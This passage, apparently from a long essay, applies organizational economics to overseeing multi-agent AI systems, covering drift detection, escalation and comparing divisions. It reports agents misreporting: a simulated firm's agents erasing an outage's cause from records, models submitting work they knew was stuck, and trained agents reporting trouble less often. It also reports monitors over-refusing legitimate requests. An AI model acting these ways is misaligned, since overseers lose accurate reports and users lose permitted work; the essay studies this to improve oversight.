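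|---|---|---|---|
| One manager | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two managers, both reading raw items | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Two managers reading raw items, a third reading their reports | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The last network handles the most batches, and its top manager never reads a raw item. An AI organization that reports continuously has a reason to adopt this design, but an overseer at the top would then rely entirely on summaries.

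Garicano and Prat trace this more familiar hierarchy to Bolton and Dewatripont's *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1994). In that model, people need time to absorb what others send them, but they can absorb it faster by specializing in one type of information. Working together is worthwhile when specialization saves more time than communication takes. Bolton and Dewatripont found that efficient networks are centralized and that every item tends to pass through the same number of people on its way to the top, which leaves little room for skipping levels.

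It is unclear how much AI agents gain from specializing in this way. The agents that Zarov and colleagues trained all had the same weights and differed only in their context, so another copy given the same files might read a report just as fast. Specialization can also hurt oversight, because an agent that reads only financial reports will not notice when they contradict engineering reports.

Combining reports also takes time, during which the world changes. Van Zandt and Radner studied managers who must keep making decisions while new data arrive. Reading a subordinate's report takes up a cycle that the manager could have used to read current data. In one of their examples, the report is always worth less than a fresh observation, so a single manager should make each decision even if additional managers are free. They compare this to reading today's newspaper instead of a subordinate's summary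 of the past five days' news.

Whether this happens depends on how quickly demand changes. Suppose that 40 shops have independent demand, that the correlation between one day's demand and the next day's is 0.9, and that a cycle takes a day. The eight managers' total is eight days old when they finish, and it explains about 19% of the variation in current total demand. If a single manager visits the shops in turn and reads one shop's latest figure each day, those figures can explain about 11%. If the correlation is 0.8, the network's total explains 3% and the single manager's figures explain 4%.

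An overseer faces a similar choice between a complete summary and a few current logs. A summary that takes eight cycles to compile leaves out drift that began after the first agents reported. This matters little if an agent is gradually doing too many literature reviews, but a great deal if it is deleting files.

### What averaging does to evidence of drift

Even a prompt and accurate summary can hide drift. Suppose each of n agents reports a number, such as the cost of its task, and the overseer sees only the average. If the numbers vary independently in normal work, each with standard deviation σ, the average has a standard deviation of σ/√n.

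If one agent drifts and its number rises by b, the average rises by only b/n. The detection score is

(b/n) / (σ/√n) = b / (σ√n)

If all the agents drift by b, the average rises by the full b, and the score is

b / (σ/√n) = b√n / σ

With 16 agents and a drift of 2σ, the score is 0.5 for isolated drift and 8 for common drift. An overseer who sets the alarm threshold halfway between the normal and drifted averages would be wrong about 40% of the time for isolated drift and about 3 times in 100,000 for common drift. These numbers are illustrative, since real reports are rarely single figures and their noise is seldom this simple.

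Seeing all 16 numbers would help somewhat with isolated drift, but the overseer doesn't know which agent to suspect, and some sound agent will usually have a high number. At a 5% false alarm rate, the overseer would catch the drift in about 13% of cases using the average and about 27% using the separate numbers. An overseer who knew which agent to check would catch it in 64%.

The score of 8 for common drift is too optimistic, because agents in one organization often have bad days together. A slow server or a difficult client may raise everybody's costs. If this shared noise has standard deviation τ, the score for common drift becomes

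b / √(τ² + σ²/n)

Averaging shrinks only the second term under the root. If τ equals σ, the score with 16 agents falls from 8 to about 1.9, and the overseer is wrong about 17% of the time. Adding more agents cannot raise the score above 2. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in a later version of their paper, use the same property of sums to show that large firms benefit more when shocks to their markets are independent than when they are common.

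Shared noise can therefore hide common drift no matter how many reports an organization collects. An overseer needs information about what else moved the average, such as the server's logs or what the same task costs when an earlier version of the model does it.

### What language models leave out

Most reports between AI agents are text, and organizations try to limit the number of words they use as well as the number of readers. Garicano and Prat describe a model in which a salesman uses a fixed set of words to tell an engineer about customers' problems. A precise word saves the engineer time, but the salesman can learn only a few words. The best vocabulary has precise words for common problems and vague ones for rare problems. In a sound organization, signs of drift are rare, so by this logic an efficient reporting format would put them under a vague heading such as "other issues".

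Language models also omit information when they summarize. The peer-reviewed study *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles to find conclusions that had become broader, such as a result about trial participants restated as a claim about patients in general. For medical articles, the odds that a summary contained such a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for models as for expert human writers. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies generally increased overgeneralization, and DeepSeek's rate rose from 26% to 67%. The Claude models had the lowest rates, at 20% or less.

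The newest models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested date from early 2025. The researchers also counted even a change from past to present tense as an overgeneralization, though this will not always mislead readers. But such small changes could matter in an agent's report. If an agent writes "the tests pass" instead of "the twelve tests I ran passed," it leaves out the limits of the check and suggests that nothing remains to be checked.

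*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) examined how often models drop a caveat that overseers particularly need, that nobody has verified an agent's claim to be authorized. Models left it out entirely in 10% to 13% of cases when summarizing, and in 36% to 90% when compressing the material into short notes for later use. Safety monitors that read text without the caveat approved risky actions much more often. Most of the models were small, so stronger ones may keep more caveats. Telling monitors to reject unverified claims did not work reliably, because some still accepted them and others began refusing legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing a claim's status in a separate field that stays attached to the claim.

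An agent may also never put its doubts into words. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that nearly chose another tool and one that never hesitated can send the same command, so the recipient cannot tell them apart. Attaching a signal of uncertainty made recipients less overconfident in every model tested. In *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen (2026) likewise got more reliable results from a hierarchy of agents by using estimates of uncertainty to coordinate them.

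Such signals are not yet standard. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no surveyed method that explicitly modelled the uncertainty of sub-agents' claims when combining them. These signals would also be of limited use against drift, because an agent that has drifted without noticing may be completely confident.

A developer could test a summarizer of agents' reports with a method from medicine. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) separately measures whether a rewritten clinical text still mentions a diagnosis and whether it keeps the original degree of uncertainty. A summarizer could likewise keep the claims in agents' reports but change how certain they sound.

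Summaries can also lose dissent. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected opinions from 3,000 people on ten public questions and had 18 models summarize them. The summaries systematically under-represented minority views. General-purpose models were also poor judges of the summaries: the correlation between their ratings and human ratings never exceeded 0.4. An overseer should therefore hesitate to ask another model whether a summary has preserved the objections. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites an earlier study's finding that summaries close in meaning to one another may still suppress minority views, and reports that one remedy worked less consistently in smaller models.

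These studies concern members of the public, but an agent that objects to its colleagues' plan also holds a minority view. In Shen and colleagues' consultancies, such objections rarely reached the final proposal. A summarizer with the same bias would make isolated drift harder to see, and would probably also omit the one report of common drift.

### A simulated firm that lost the cause

Rohit Krishnan's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, on Strange Loop Canon, describes an experiment in which a fact was lost as information passed between agents in a simulated company. The five agents had roles such as finance controller and engineering lead. An important customer had suffered an outage, partly because of a decision to hold back an approval. The finance agent wrote about "release timing" without mentioning the decision. The engineering agent read that note and wrote one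 about the release sequence, which also omitted the hold. The operations lead then changed the work order to "monitoring".

By the sixth round, the company's records no longer contained the cause of the outage. The billing system showed the outage clock as stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to require a customer credit and a review. Each agent had described the part of the problem that concerned its own job, and no single note was an obvious lie. A single agent given the same scenario kept accurate records.

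An overseer who read only the billing record would have missed the fault. But the agents' written reasons for changing official records contradicted the changes, so anyone who compared the two could have found it.

The experiment shows that this can happen, though not how often. Krishnan found scenarios that produced the failure only after trying several in which the agents behaved well. Some of those made the temptation to lie too obvious. In others, all the agents could read one shared document, and the company behaved like a group editing a single note. Krishnan regarded those versions as too simple to be good tests, but they are encouraging for designers because a shared document is easy to provide.

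### Letting reports skip levels

Skip-level reporting is an obvious remedy for these losses. In Radner's eight-manager network, the top manager reads 5 of the 40 figures directly. A drift of 2σ in one of those five has a detection score of 2, compared with about 0.3 in the total of all 40. An overseer who receives some original reports along with the summaries can also compare the two to see what the summarizer tends to leave out.

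An overseer with limited attention may have to choose between group averages and original reports. Suppose that 256 agents work in 16 groups of 16 and the overseer has time to read 16 documents. Sixteen group averages cover every agent, but a 2σ drift in one agent has a score of only 0.5 in its group's average. With one original report from each group, the score is 2 if the drifted agent's report is included, but the chance of that is only 1 in 16. Reading only 16 originals is less of a drawback for detecting drift common to all the agents. A common drift of 2σ still has a score of 8 across the 16 reports if their noise is independent, and if the agents share most of their noise, the other 240 reports would add little.

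This problem would remain even if subordinates handed over their complete working states, the advantage that Imas and colleagues emphasize. A manager with 16 subordinates would have to fit 16 complete contexts into its own context window, and would again have to choose what to leave out.

Human firms seem to use skip-level reporting rarely. *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm* (Cukrowski, 1995) quotes Radner's observation that AT&T had a name for the practice but that it did not appear to be widespread. One possible reason, according to Cukrowski, is that when errors matter and the choices differ, the fast network is sure to be efficient only if all its members have the same objectives. Schulte and Grüner's favourable result assumes they do, and drift would break that assumption. The case for skipping levels in an AI organization should therefore rest on what the overseer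 can learn from original reports, rather than on Radner's proof that it is fast.

Software can reduce the attention this requires. In the system that Zarov and colleagues built, an agent could follow a channel in full, receive only a snippet of each post with a pointer to the rest, or mute it. Any agent could also read a colleague's full trace. An overseer with similar access could read short summaries by default and open the original when something looked odd. Waites cites the organization theorist Jay Galbraith's view that narrow channels are enough for routine work, while uncertain, interdependent work needs wider ones. This suggests spending the overseer's limited reading time on unfamiliar tasks.

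The overseer should have this access without depending on agents to volunteer information. In safety tests, the agents that Zarov and colleagues trained almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves. But as training went on, they became less likely to report trouble to humans in two of three scenarios, an attempted takeover and a cyberattack. The researchers suspect this happened because training never rewarded outside reporting, though they did not test this.

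It also matters who reads the originals, and when. In Krishnan's company, all five agents received the decisive evidence in the fifth round, but they had already written their accounts, and none of them corrected the record. A manager who had approved those accounts might not correct them either after seeing the same evidence. A reader who has not yet seen the summary, such as a fresh copy of the model with access to the original tickets and messages, would have no earlier account to defend.

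## Passing up only the problems an agent cannot solve

An organization can save its managers much of this reading by having agents report only the problems they cannot solve. Human firms have long worked this way, and economists call it management by exception. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) quotes Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, who wrote in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

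Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, showed that it is natural for workers to pass up only the problems they cannot solve when it is hard to find out who can solve a given problem. Production workers learn to handle the most common or easiest problems, and specialists deal with the rest.

### How many workers one manager can serve

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) uses a simple two-layer version of the model. Learning to solve another type of problem takes resources, and so does asking a manager. Workers learn the most common types because that saves the most questions. If a worker knew a rare type and the manager a common one, they could reduce the number of questions by swapping types.

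Let F be the share of problems that a worker solves alone. Let h be the time a manager spends on each referral, where a worker gets one problem per unit of time. Each worker then uses h(1 − F) of the manager's time, and the span of control is

s = 1 / (h(1 − F))

If h is 0.1 and workers solve 80% of their problems, one manager can serve 50 workers. If the workers learn to solve 95%, the manager can serve 200. The manager handles ten referrals per unit of time either way, but the share of problems the manager sees falls from 20% to 5%.

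The firm also has to decide how much its workers should learn. In the model, it should teach them to solve another type of problem as long as the lesson costs less than the value of the manager's time it saves. This calculation doesn't include what the manager learns about the workers from their questions.

### What escalations reveal about drift

Escalation means passing a problem or concern up to a higher layer. Under management by exception, an agent escalates only the problems it knows it cannot solve. The model assumes that workers can tell whether they have solved a problem, but a drifted agent may be wrong about this. An agent that now treats the literature review as its main goal will finish the review, believe it has succeeded and escalate nothing. Its manager receives the same referrals as before the drift, so the referrals have a detection score of zero.

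Some kinds of drift do change the number of referrals. Suppose an agent normally refers 20 of every 100 problems, then becomes overconfident and keeps a quarter of those for itself, so it refers only 15. If the problems are independent, the number normally varies with a standard deviation of 4, so the drop of 5 gives a detection score of about 1.25. For a more capable agent that normally refers 5 in 100, the same overconfidence lowers the number to 3.75 on average, and the score is only about 0.57.

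Capability matters much less for common drift, because a manager can add up the referrals from all the agents. If each agent handles 100 problems, 50 agents of the first kind normally send up 1,000 referrals in total, and so do 200 of the second. If a quarter of those referrals stop coming, the score is above 8 in both cases, provided the agents' problems vary independently. More capable agents therefore mainly make isolated drift harder to detect.

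A fall in referrals can also have innocent causes, such as better agents, easier problems or decisions by managers. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes customer-service agents at the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose escalation thresholds can be adjusted when staffing is tight. It also derives the best policy for an agent with only one unresolved requirement left, in which two thresholds on the number of failed searches determine whether the agent should search again or ask a person. An overseer who tracks referrals needs a record of any changes to thresholds like these, because otherwise they could mistake an adjustment made during a busy week for drift.

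### Cheaper questions and cheaper knowledge

New technology can make it easier for workers to learn or easier for them to ask, and in the model these have opposite effects. When learning becomes easier, workers know more, solve more problems themselves and ask less, so each manager can serve more of them. When asking becomes easier, workers learn less and rely more on their managers. The span can then rise or fall, because workers ask more questions but each takes less of the manager's time. For example, if the time per question, h, halves from 0.1 to 0.05 and the share of problems workers solve themselves falls from 80% to 60%, the span stays at 50, but the manager now sees 40% of the problems instead of 20%.

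Bloom and colleagues tested these predictions on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Interviewers asked plant managers how much authority they had over various decisions. For example, they asked how much the plant could invest without permission from headquarters. The researchers combined the answers with data on each firm's software.

Plant managers had more autonomy where firms used enterprise resource planning, software that brings a company's data together in one system. Where firms used computer-assisted design and manufacturing, workers had more autonomy and plant managers had more people reporting directly to them. Where firms used data networks, which make communication easier, plant managers had less autonomy. Workers also had less autonomy, but that result was not statistically significant.

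The effects were modest. A 22-percentage-point increase in the use of enterprise resource planning was associated with an increase of 0.025 standard deviations in plant managers' autonomy. Most of the evidence is correlational, though Bloom and colleagues found stronger results when they used firms' distance from where the leading planning software originated, and differences in telecommunications costs, to isolate cause and effect.

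Acquiring knowledge and communicating are both becoming easier for AI agents. A more capable model knows more without further training by its user, which should reduce escalation, while easier messaging between agents should increase it. The theory alone does not determine which effect is stronger. Questions to a person still take human time to read, so as models improve, AI organizations may keep many questions between agents while sending fewer and fewer to the human overseer.

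### AI agents in the knowledge hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs added AI agents to Garicano's model. In their version, all the AI agents have the same knowledge, so an AI manager could solve only what an AI worker had already solved. A firm therefore never puts AI on both layers, and AI workers refer the problems they cannot solve to the most knowledgeable people. If AI knows as much as people who now specialize in solving others' problems, each person who remains in that role serves more workers than before.

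Real AI organizations use copies of one model as both orchestrator and sub-agent, so a sub-agent has little reason to ask its orchestrator for general knowledge. But the orchestrator may have seen the user's request, or have tools and permissions that the sub-agent lacks. Questions between copies should therefore mostly concern missing information and authority. Giving every agent the original instruction reduces control loss, but it would also remove some of the reasons to ask.

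Ide and Talamàs also assume that everyone's knowledge is perfectly observable. A firm in their model therefore knows how many problems an agent should refer, and could recognize one that refers too few. Developers rarely know this about an AI agent on a new kind of task, so an agent that refers few problems may be either very capable or overconfident.

A later model, from *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024), shows how better AI changes what people see when workers and machines have different strengths. Machines try each problem first and refer their failures to a person, who spends as long on a referral as on any other problem. In one numerical example, machines solve 40% of problems, people could solve another 20%, and neither can solve the remaining 40%. A person can therefore solve a third of the referrals.

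Suppose the machines improve and take over half of the problems that neither machines nor people could solve and a quarter of those that only people could. Referrals fall from 60% of all problems to 35%, and people can solve 43% of those referrals. Their time is more productive, and each person can serve 2.9 machines instead of 1.7. But people also see less of the machines' work, and they see only the failures that the machines recognized. Their higher success rate on referrals is no evidence that the machines handled the other 65% of problems as the principal intended.

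### Why subordinates withhold bad news

An agent that recognizes a problem may not report it. *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015) surveys the reasons this happens in human firms and uses a simple model to explain one of them. A boss must decide whether to continue a project, and a subordinate who wants it to continue has good, bad or terrible news about it. If the subordinate's bias is strong enough, the subordinate recommends stopping only when the news is terrible.

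For example, suppose success is worth 100 to the boss and stopping now is worth 40. The chance of success is 90% after good news, 30% after bad news and zero after terrible news. The boss would stop after bad news, because continuing is worth only 30. A subordinate who values success at 100 but stopping at only 20 would rather continue, and so recommends continuing after both good and bad news. If good news occurs 60% of the time and the other two 20% each, a quarter of the recommendations to continue conceal bad news. The boss still does best to follow them, since those projects succeed 75% of the time.

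Garicano and Rayo illustrate this with the "London whale" scandal at the bank JPMorgan. A trader and his direct boss obscured large losses for months by valuing trades at the most favourable prices of the day. Top management did not know how much the bank had lost, and the trader continued his strategy. The survey also mentions a model of "yes-men", who avoid contradicting a manager's beliefs because the manager might conclude they do not understand the problem.

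A subordinate may also withhold information to protect a boss who might have to answer for knowing it. In 2002, the White House Counsel reportedly told President George W. Bush that, for his own protection, he did not need to know the details of the interrogation programme. The same motive could limit reporting in AI organizations even if the agents are entirely candid, because the people who design the reporting system may prefer not to hear certain things.

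AI agents may be biased towards finishing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that current training rewards completing tasks and pleasing users, and does not penalize a model for confidently solving the wrong problem. An agent trained this way might, like the biased subordinate, stop only when continuing is hopeless. Unlike the subordinate, it may continue out of a habit formed in training, without calculating how the boss will react.

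### Whether AI agents ask for help

Trinh and colleagues measured this with 300 tasks in software engineering and database queries. They left three to five gaps in each task by removing information or making the instructions ambiguous or contradictory. One task was to count the "quick pit stops" in motor races, with no definition of "quick". Agents almost never succeeded by guessing, but they could ask a simulated person for help. This was a language model that supplied the missing information only if a question addressed one of the gaps.

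The table shows the results for database queries. A task counts as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Completed with full information | Completed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
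| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

In software engineering, no model completed more than 9.4% of the tasks when it had to ask, and none asked about more than 36.2% of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know enough about ordinary engineering practice to make a plausible guess, even when that guess is wrong for the task.

Agents found most gaps only after starting work. When Opus 4.6 could read the database task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An orchestrator that invites questions only when it hands out a task would miss most gaps.

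The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models usually acted on a mistaken belief without noticing that anything was missing. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classified under alignment, Opus 4.6 recognized in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. An overseer who read that reasoning could have found the problem even though the agent never escalated it. Reading the GPT models' reasoning would probably help less, because they usually did not know they had a problem.

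These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may ask more often. The researchers also chose tasks that agents could hardly complete without asking, so the completion rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. The benchmark did not test whether agents report mistakes they have already made. Related evidence comes from the agents that submitted work they knew was incomplete, and from Zarov and colleagues, who found that their agents became less likely to report trouble to humans during training. In the consultancy experiments, some agents did raise ethical concerns, but their colleagues ignored them.

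### Training agents to ask, or requiring routine reports

Developers can train agents to ask more questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward for each question that addressed a gap, a small penalty for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. The model asked better questions and completed more held-out tasks. Training on either database queries or software engineering also improved its questions in the other, which suggests that it had learned something general about recognizing uncertainty.

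This is good evidence that training can reduce silent guessing, but weaker evidence that it can expose drift. The reward depended on a list of gaps that people had prepared, and nobody can list drift they have not yet discovered. The penalty for irrelevant questions might also discourage an agent from mentioning something that seems routine to it but would alarm an overseer.

An organization could instead require agents to report all their work, including what they believe they completed successfully. This would answer the main objection to management by exception, but the manager would need time to read the reports. In the example with a span of 200, suppose a routine report takes the manager a tenth as long to read as a referral. Each agent then needs 0.005 of the manager's time for referrals and 0.0095 for routine reports, and the span falls to about 69. Reading a random selection would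 take less of the manager's time, and so would having another model read the reports first.

Having agents pass up only the problems they cannot solve works best if someone can verify their reports. Garicano and Rayo note that when a boss can verify what a subordinate discloses, even a strongly biased subordinate ends up sharing everything. Subordinates with the best news disclose it, so silence suggests worse news. Those with the next-best news then disclose theirs, and so on down. When the boss cannot verify the message, a biased subordinate can call bad news good, and requiring more messages does not help.

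AI organizations have an advantage here because their logs do not depend on the agents' own accounts. A required report should therefore consist of facts such as the files changed, the tests run and the time spent on each part of the task, and leave the judgement of success to somebody else. An agent that has spent most of a research project on the literature review may sincerely report that everything is going well, but an overseer could still see from the log where the time went.

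## Dividing agents by product or by function

An overseer who sees in a log that an agent spent six hours on a literature review still has to decide whether that is too long. The time a similar agent spent on a similar review would be a useful standard, but whether the organization has such an agent depends on how it divides the work.

### The two forms

Economists call a firm made up of specialized departments a U-form (unitary form), and a firm made up of self-contained product or regional divisions an M-form (multidivisional form). *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Form* (Maskin, Qian and Xu, 2000) uses the car makers Ford and General Motors as examples. Before the Second World War, Ford had separate departments for production, sales and purchasing, and each depended on the others. General Motors under Alfred Sloan had fairly self-contained divisions such as Chevrolet, Pontiac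 and Oldsmobile.

The historian Alfred Chandler documented in *Strategy and Structure* (1962) how large American companies moved from the U-form to the M-form. Williamson, in *Microanalytic Business History*, attributes the move to two weaknesses of large U-forms. Top managers could not handle the volume of daily decisions that reached them, and department heads sometimes pursued their department's goals at the firm's expense. In the M-form, divisions run their own daily operations, while a general office monitors them, moves money between them and plans strategy. Williamson calls a firm that has divisions but no strong general office a holding company, which is "little more than a corporate shell."

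AI organizations face the same choice. Suppose one has to write market reports on 20 countries. In a U-form, one group of agents would find the data for all 20 countries, another would analyse it and a third would write the reports. In an M-form, each group would produce complete reports on a few countries.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* advises developers not to divide agents by type of work. When separate agents plan, write, test and review the same software, every handoff loses context. In one experiment, agents with specialized roles like these used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic recommends that the agent that builds a feature also test it. It gives research on Asian and European markets as an example of work that separate agents can do well.

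Specialization still has some advantages for AI agents. According to Anthropic, an agent with 20 or more tools often struggles to choose the right one, and different jobs can need conflicting instructions, such as being patient with customers but strict about code. But the gains are probably smaller than in human firms. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) points out that an agent can switch roles without the retraining a person would need.

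### Judging one manager by another's results

Maskin and colleagues asked which form makes it easier to tell whether a manager has done a good job. Their model has two regions, two industries and four plants, one for each industry in each region. Unpredictable shocks hit a whole industry, a whole region or the whole economy, and a manager can prepare for each of them. For example, a regional manager can strengthen the river banks before a flood, and the manager in charge of agriculture can stock up on sprays before a plague of locusts. The output of the plant in industry i and region r is

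x = eᵢ + eᵣ + e + θᵢ + δᵣ + η

The three e terms are the efforts of the managers responsible for the industry, the region and the whole economy, and θᵢ, δᵣ and η are the corresponding shocks. Headquarters sees only the outputs, so it cannot tell directly whether bad luck or a lack of preparation caused a bad year.

Middle managers run regions in the M-form and industries in the U-form. Maskin and colleagues prove that the choice of form affects only the middle managers' incentives. Headquarters can give managers at the top and bottom equally good incentives under either form.

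Headquarters can judge a middle manager better by also looking at the other manager's results. If both regions had a bad year, the cause was probably something that affected both. The benefit depends on the conditional variance, which is the variation that remains in one manager's results once the other's are known. The form with the smaller conditional variances gives middle managers better incentives. If one manager's conditional variance is smaller under the M-form and the other's is smaller under the U-form, the model does not rank the two forms.

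The condition is simpler when the regions are statistically alike, the industries are too, and regional shocks are unrelated to industrial ones. The M-form is then at least as good if and only if

V(region) − C(regions) ≤ V(industry) − C(industries)

where V is the variance of a shock and C is the covariance between the two shocks of the same kind, a measure of how far they move together. Suppose all the shocks have a variance of 4, the regional shocks have a covariance of 3 and the industrial shocks a covariance of 1. The left side is 1 and the right side is 3, so headquarters should organize by region.

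### Evidence from Chinese state enterprises

China's planned economy resembled an M-form, because its provinces and counties were nearly self-sufficient, while the Soviet Union was a U-form with about 60 specialized ministries. Maskin and colleagues tested whether regions were easier to compare than industries, using data on 520 Chinese state-owned enterprises from 1986 to 1991. After allowing for labour and capital, they estimated regional and industrial shocks from the enterprises' output and calculated the conditional variances.

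With enterprises grouped by province, both conditional variances were smaller for regions than for industries in 44 of 63 comparisons. With larger regions, the same was true in 25 of 36. In all the other comparisons, neither regions nor industries had the smaller value for both variances.

These results support the theory, but not strongly. Six years of data were too few for a formal statistical test, and the comparisons reuse the same few provinces and industries, so they are not 63 independent confirmations. China had also been making its regions self-sufficient since the late 1950s, which may have made them more alike.

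Maskin and colleagues also looked for signs that the Chinese government compared regions. Provinces that rose in the rankings for economic growth between 1976 and 1986 tended to gain seats per head on the Communist Party's Central Committee. Changes in growth rank explain 67% of the variation in their index of political gains, but this result depends heavily on Beijing, which ranked first for growth in both years. Recalculating the regression from their published rankings without Beijing lowers the figure to about 10%, and the relationship is no longer statistically significant.

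### What a comparison does for detection

The managers in this model may work too little, which is not the main worry about AI agents, but the statistics apply equally to drift. If comparing two units removes much of the noise from their results, any change that affects only one of them is easier to see.

Suppose two divisions do similar work, and the overseer sees the cost of a batch of reports from each. Difficult clients and slow servers add the same noise to both costs, with a variance of 9. Each division's cost also has its own noise, with a variance of 1. One division then drifts, and its cost rises by 3.

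Judged alone, the drifted division's cost has a variance of 10, so the detection score is 3/√10, or 0.95. An overseer who also sees the other division's cost can use it to predict what the drifted division's cost should have been. The best prediction leaves a variance of

10 − 9²/10 = 1.9

The score is then 3/√1.9, or 2.18. With an alarm threshold halfway between the normal and drifted averages, the overseer is wrong 14% of the time instead of 32%.

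If both divisions drift by 3, comparing them makes the drift harder to detect. The second division's higher cost leads the overseer to expect a rise of 2.7 in the first, so only 0.3 looks unusual, and the score falls to 0.22. The average of the two costs scores 0.97 for this common drift, which is still poor because averaging does not remove shared noise. An overseer therefore needs to look at both the average and the difference, and needs other evidence about what a normal cost would be.

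Comparison helps only if the units have a lot in common. Suppose the two units are departments of a U-form, one analysing data and the other writing, and their costs share only 1 of the total variance of 10. Knowing the writers' costs then leaves a variance of 9.9 in the analysts' costs, and the score stays at 0.95.

More divisions make the comparison better. Compared with nine sound divisions, the drifted one has a score of 2.85, close to the maximum of 3. More divisions also make it easier to identify which one has drifted. If there are only two and their costs differ, the overseer can't tell which has drifted without knowing whether drift raises or lowers costs. Comparing both with a third division would usually show which one it is.

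The theory also assumes that managers choose their efforts independently, which copies of one model may not do even if they never communicate.

### What mixing models would gain and cost

Divisions that run on the same model are easy to compare because they work in similar ways, but for the same reason they are likely to drift in the same direction. An organization could run its divisions on different models, so that a fault in one model would show up as a difference between divisions.

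This would add noise to the comparison, because different models tend to behave differently. Suppose it raises the variance of each division's own noise from 1 to 3, while the variance of the shared noise stays at 9. The table shows the detection scores for a drift of 3.

| What drifts | Both divisions use one model | Each division uses a different model |
|---|---|---|
| One division only | 2.18 | 1.31 |
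| Every copy of one model | 0.22 | 1.31 |
| Both divisions, whatever their model | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Mixing models helps a lot against drift that comes from one model but hardly helps if both models drift in the same way, so its value depends on how different the models' faults are. Mixing also makes isolated drift harder to detect.

Current evidence suggests that different models' errors overlap considerably. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even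 those from different developers and with different architectures.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which could have affected the figures. Possible reasons for the similarity include overlapping training data and similar methods of training on human feedback.

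Neither study measured drift, and two models that give the same wrong answer to a question might still respond differently to a long task or a misleading instruction. But if models' errors become more correlated as the models become more accurate, a developer who mixes only the best models may gain less than expected. Using a weaker model for variety would lower the quality of its division's work.

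An organization with four divisions could run two on each of two models and make both kinds of comparison. Suppose the variance of 3 in the mixed case consists of 2 from the model and 1 from the division. Comparing two divisions on the same model then gives a score of 2.17 for isolated drift. Comparing the two pairs' averages gives a score of 1.42 for drift that affects every copy of one model. Drift in all four divisions would still be hard to detect, with a score of about 0.3.

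### Trying a change in one division first

If a developer replaces the model in every agent at once, all the divisions may drift in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal it. Replacing the model in one division first leaves the others as a baseline. Any drift the new model causes is then confined to that division during the trial.

In the example with one original model, comparing the trial division with its sibling would bring both error rates below 5% after three batches of reports, if the noise is independent from batch to batch and unaffected by the change. Judging the trial division alone would take 13 batches.

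Qian, Roland and Xu (2005), in *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations*, explain why small trials suit the M-form. They assume that all managers are loyal, as in team theory, and focus on whether the parts of a product fit together. In their example, a company makes two trucks, and neither will run unless its engine matches its body. Using the same parts in both trucks would save money, but failing to do so is less serious.

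In the M-form, each truck has one manager, who can make its engine and body fit. In the U-form, one manager is responsible for both engines and another for both bodies, so the top manager has to match them using the two managers' messages. Each message is correct with probability λ, so both are correct with probability λ². In a firm with m functions, all the messages are correct with probability λᵐ. If λ is 0.9, the match succeeds 81% of the time with two functions and 59% of the time with five. The arithmetic is the same as in Williamson's model of control loss, except that the losses grow with the number of functions instead of layers.

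The U-form has advantages too. Its trucks share parts more easily, and only the top manager has to learn how to match new parts. In the M-form, each division's manager has to learn this separately.

If a firm doesn't know whether a new design is good or bad, an M-form can try it on one truck and leave the other unchanged. If the design is bad, the firm loses output on only one truck, and the second manager hasn't had to learn the design.

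A small trial in the U-form changes one function, such as the engines of both trucks. The new engines first have to fit the old bodies and, if the design works, the new bodies later. The firm therefore has to match engines to bodies twice, relying on accurate messages each time, and neither truck stays unchanged in case the trial fails. Qian and colleagues prove that a U-form always does better by changing everything at once than by running such a trial, even if messages are perfectly accurate.

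Suppose that learning costs for the whole M-form equal one period's output, that the firm values each period at 90% of the one before, and that the divisions lose nothing by using different parts. Their formulas then imply that the M-form should try a design in one division first if its chance of being good is between about 10% and 69%, and in both at once if the chance is higher. A U-form with a λ of 0.9 should not try a design whose chance is below about 17%. But if messages were perfect, the U-form would do better than the M-form for any design with a chance above about 34%, because it pays the learning costs only once.

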